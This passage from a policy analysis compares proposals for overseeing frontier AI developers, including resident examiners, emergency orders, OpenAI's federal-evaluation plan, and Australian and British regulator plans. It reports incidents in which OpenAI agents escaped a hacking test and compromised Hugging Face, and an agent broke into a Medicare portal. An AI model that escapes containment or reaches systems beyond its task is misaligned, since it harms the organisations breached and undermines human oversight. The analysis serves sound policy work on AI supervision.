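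An examiner can test these figures. Suppose ten engineers each spend four hours a day reviewing agents' work, at ten minutes per item. They can check 240 items a day. If the agents produce 2,000 items a day, the engineers can review at most 12% of them at that pace. If the company reported 50%, its engineers would be spending less than two and a half minutes on each item. The examiner could work this out without knowing what the agents might do wrong, and the report would be a warning that people were losing the ability to notice the agents' mistakes.

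### Two devices for unforeseen hazards

Examiners would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the developer's framework addresses. Their report could then justify an emergency order.

1. A senior official in a post named by the statute, advised by technical staff, orders the developer to stop developing, using or releasing a model, to add a safeguard, or to recall the model. The order takes effect at once.
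2. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government has asked a court to extend it.
3. If the government has asked, the order stays in force while the court considers the case quickly. It lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI leaves open.
4. The court may uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The ruling is open to appeal.

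The official would not need a rule that described the hazard. The "substantial evidence" standard also suits new hazards because it requires less than proof that something is more likely than not. In American administrative law, the term means roughly what a reasonable person could accept as adequate.

The requirement that harm be "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a resident examiner at OpenAI had learned on 5 July 2026 that agents had caused an internal service to fail, and that staff had seen an agent on the internet in May. If an official had halted the hacking tests on 6 July, the order would have lapsed on 9 July unless the government had petitioned a court. The agents began to compromise Hugging Face on 11 July. To keep the tests stopped until then, government lawyers would have had to argue that severe harm was imminent, and they might well have lost, because their only evidence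 would have been a broken service and an agent that had been online.

The examiners' special duty to report also excludes dangers that a company's framework already addresses. Autonomy is one of the five domains, so OpenAI could have said that its framework already addressed agents that escape, and the examiner would then have had no special duty to report the danger. ARI could fix this by requiring examiners to report any imminent severe risk, whether or not a document mentions it.

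### A fictional dispute at Unicorn AI

To show how the law might work, ARI also published *The Frontier Scenario*, which follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, for a year. Unicorn is the twelfth developer to fall under the law. Within weeks of filing its framework, it receives a resident team of 10 to 12 federal examiners. They can read its test results and its records of who raised which concern with whom, but they don't approve its research or product decisions. Because they are there every day, they would notice if a test that used to take six weeks took two.

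Unicorn must notify the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version without its safeguards, using tools that Unicorn has never seen. Unicorn's own tests had put the model just below its hacking threshold, but the federal team gets further and concludes that the model is above the threshold.

The head of the resident team sends Unicorn a letter, and the company has seven days to respond. It proposes better elicitation, a repeat of its own tests and more safeguards. Internal use of the model stops in the meantime, as Unicorn's framework requires. The dispute ends within a few weeks and never becomes public. The regulator later makes the better testing method a minimum standard for all developers and gives them 60 days to update their frameworks.

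This is a plausible account of a dispute about a listed hazard with an agreed threshold and a cooperative company. The story never shows how officials would handle an unlisted hazard, and the company's lawyers never fight the findings. Unicorn's competitors learn about the weak tests only when the standard changes, although some may be making the same mistake.

In ARI's story, the government does not evaluate models during training, so its formal tests would have come too late for July's breach, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Resident examiners might have noticed the breach if they had been following the test records. The federal tests would also carry a risk of escape, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the same kind of exercise, a hacking test of a model with its safeguards removed. The government's isolated environment would have to contain the model better than OpenAI's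 did.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order that created the voluntary review. The paper proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would run the evaluations and could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response.

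Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. ARI's hypothetical company can also go ahead if the testers find nothing within 30 days, so neither proposal makes the developer wait for a late government review. If the testers do find something, ARI's plan would require the company to resolve the finding before release, while OpenAI's would let it publish an explanation and release the model anyway.

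A published warning would still have some effect, because a developer that ignored one and then caused the predicted harm would have difficulty arguing in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Politicians would also be less tempted to misuse an agency that can't block releases. But warnings work through embarrassment and lawsuits, which are weak deterrents for a company in a close race and do little if the damage can't be undone.

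OpenAI's proposal covered some of what happens before release. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review internal use, monitoring and progress toward AI that improves itself. But the proposal's duty to report critical incidents was limited to "deployed models", so it probably would not have applied to July's breach. OpenAI dropped that limit in August, when it asked California to cover training and evaluation.

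The two plans also differ on state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by meeting a federal one only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects at least as well. Compliance would not give the company immunity from lawsuits. ARI's approach is safer for unforeseen hazards because a state could act on a danger that Congress had missed, but developers might have to follow several sets of rules.

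### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia has moved toward a regulator because of its own accident. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff read the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

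A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one. But the government itself lost more than a week, so a reporting law also needs an office that reads the reports and knows whom to contact.

On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections. The ministers' joint statement, quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, said that these would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". A new regulator would enforce them with significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Companies would have to:

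- keep up security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety frameworks;
- respond to updated standards.

The government has not published a bill, though legislation is due in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists undecided questions, including which companies the law will cover, what counts as a serious risk, what "rapidly" means, and how much access evaluators will get to proprietary models.

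A separate review of the breach made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Ministers are to consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of hacking by agents, whether or not anyone was hurt. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence could cover an unlisted hazard, though prosecutors would still have to show which steps had been reasonable.

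The proposal for resident examiners comes from a parliamentary committee and is not among the government's six duties. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wrote to the prime minister in October, recommending that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report on safety. The committee's final report envisages evaluators with "employee-like access", the phrase Sam Altman had used for OpenAI's own programme. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) adds that developers that train models abroad might satisfy the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would be sensible for a country that hosts none of the leading developers, but it would depend on the institutes' access, which is still voluntary in Britain and America.

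The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment and suspend services.

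| Proposal | Who would examine | Could officials stop a model? | Provision for unlisted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Resident federal examiners and separate federal testers | Yes, but an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Examiners must report imminent, severe ones |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | No | None specific; CAISI can recommend safeguards |
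| Australian government | Independent evaluators | Not yet stated | General duty to manage serious risks |
| British committee | Independent verifiers and a new regulator | Yes, including during training | General duty to prevent harm |

### What resident examiners have caught and missed

The best evidence for close supervision comes from banking. The Federal Reserve gives more attention to the largest banks in each of its districts. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared these banks with similar banks that received less attention because they were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks with more attention held less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study did not measure whether supervisors worked on site, and bad loans are the most familiar hazard in banking,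 so it does not show that resident examiners would find hazards no standard anticipates.

Examiners do worse when a danger arises somewhere they aren't looking. In the London Whale affair of 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The New York Times reported that none of the roughly 110 federal examiners working at the bank was in that unit. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that its New York staff had recognised years earlier that the unit needed a full examination but had never carried one out. An AI regulator would also have to choose where to put ten people in a company with thousands of staff.

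The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at US nuclear plants since the late 1970s. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of several signs of the leak but had not recognised what they meant. But because it had resident inspectors, the NRC could check accident guidelines at every plant within weeks of the Fukushima accident.

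Supervisors understood the hazard at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, whose value fell as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. It was smaller than the banks whose supervision ARI wants to copy, but it had a dedicated Federal Reserve team. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade its rating when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

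Staff told the reviewers that a change of policy at the top had put them under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. So resident examiners can identify a problem and still achieve little if their superiors don't back them. ARI's seven-day deadline for responding to a finding addresses this well, as long as the regulator enforces it.

Examiners may also come to see things as the company does, which economists call capture. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its president's request and found a culture of deference in which staff were reluctant to speak up. ARI would rotate the examiners and restrict moves between the regulator and the companies, much as the NRC has traditionally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant. With rotation, examiners lose some of the familiarity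 that makes a resident useful. The restrictions on moves could also deter good candidates, because in AI the few employers who want their skills are the companies they would examine.

### Are there enough examiners?

A team of 11 at each of the 12 companies in ARI's story would require 132 resident examiners, more than three times the staff of the EU's evaluation unit, and the government would also need people to test models. At an illustrative $400,000 per examiner per year, including overheads, the residents alone would cost about $53 million a year, more than five times CAISI's budget. The companies spend far more than that, but money may not be enough. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of his government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?"

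Both American proposals include ways around government pay scales. ARI suggests using the special hiring powers of a national laboratory. OpenAI suggests using the hiring powers with which the Commerce Department staffed its semiconductor subsidy program, and bringing in experienced researchers for temporary tours of duty. A government that could hire only 40 qualified people would do better to place full teams at the three or four most capable developers than to send three people to each of 12 developers.

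### Could examiners keep trade secrets?

Resident examiners would see unreleased models, research plans and security weaknesses, and a leak could help a rival company or a foreign government. ARI would keep the quarterly reports confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. In bank supervision, such protections mostly work but sometimes fail. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million after one of its bankers, formerly of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there.

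Companies have the strongest case for secrecy over model weights and training methods, which examiners rarely need to take off the premises. Their case is much weaker for safety failures. If an examiner at one developer discovers a new way for agents to escape, the other developers need to know within days, and the blueprint provides no quick way to tell them. The regulator could send every resident team a description of the failure without naming the company or revealing how its model works.

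### Could a president misuse an emergency order?

An official with the power to stop a release could use it to punish a company or help its rival. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made this worry concrete. ARI's design would improve on that episode because the statute would specify who may act and on what grounds, and the government would have to justify its order to a judge or let it lapse.

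Even so, 72 hours is long enough to spoil a product launch, and the order could continue for an unspecified period while the court considers it. Congress could set that period at, say, two weeks and forbid a second order on the same facts. Congress should also make this procedure the only way to halt a model. ARI's blueprint doesn't do so, which means an administration that expected to lose in court could use export controls again.

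The opposite failure is at least as likely, because a president who sees AI as a race may never sign an emergency order, however alarming the examiners' report. Giving the power to an official whom the president cannot easily dismiss would help with both problems, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's ability to create such posts. ARI's law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would limit the damage if officials abused the law, but companies could also stall until it expired.

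### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

A fixed regulatory cost is a greater burden on smaller companies. If each developer had to pay for its own team of 11 examiners, at an illustrative cost of $4.4 million a year, a company with a $100 million training budget would spend the equivalent of 4.4% of that budget, while one with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.04%. ARI calls for dedicated government funding but does not specify a source. If the industry paid, a fee proportional to each company's spending on computation would be fairer than a flat fee.

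The thresholds exempt most start-ups, and published standards are easier for a newcomer to follow than the confidential federal framework. The content of the standards is more likely to entrench the leading developers. The regulator would draw the standards partly from those developers' own practices, and a rule modelled on how OpenAI tests its agents could suit only a company with OpenAI's computing budget. A smaller developer with a safer design might then have to pay for safeguards against a problem it doesn't have. ARI leaves the final decision on every standard to the regulator, but this helps only if the regulator's staff know enough to accept a method that the leading companies don't use.
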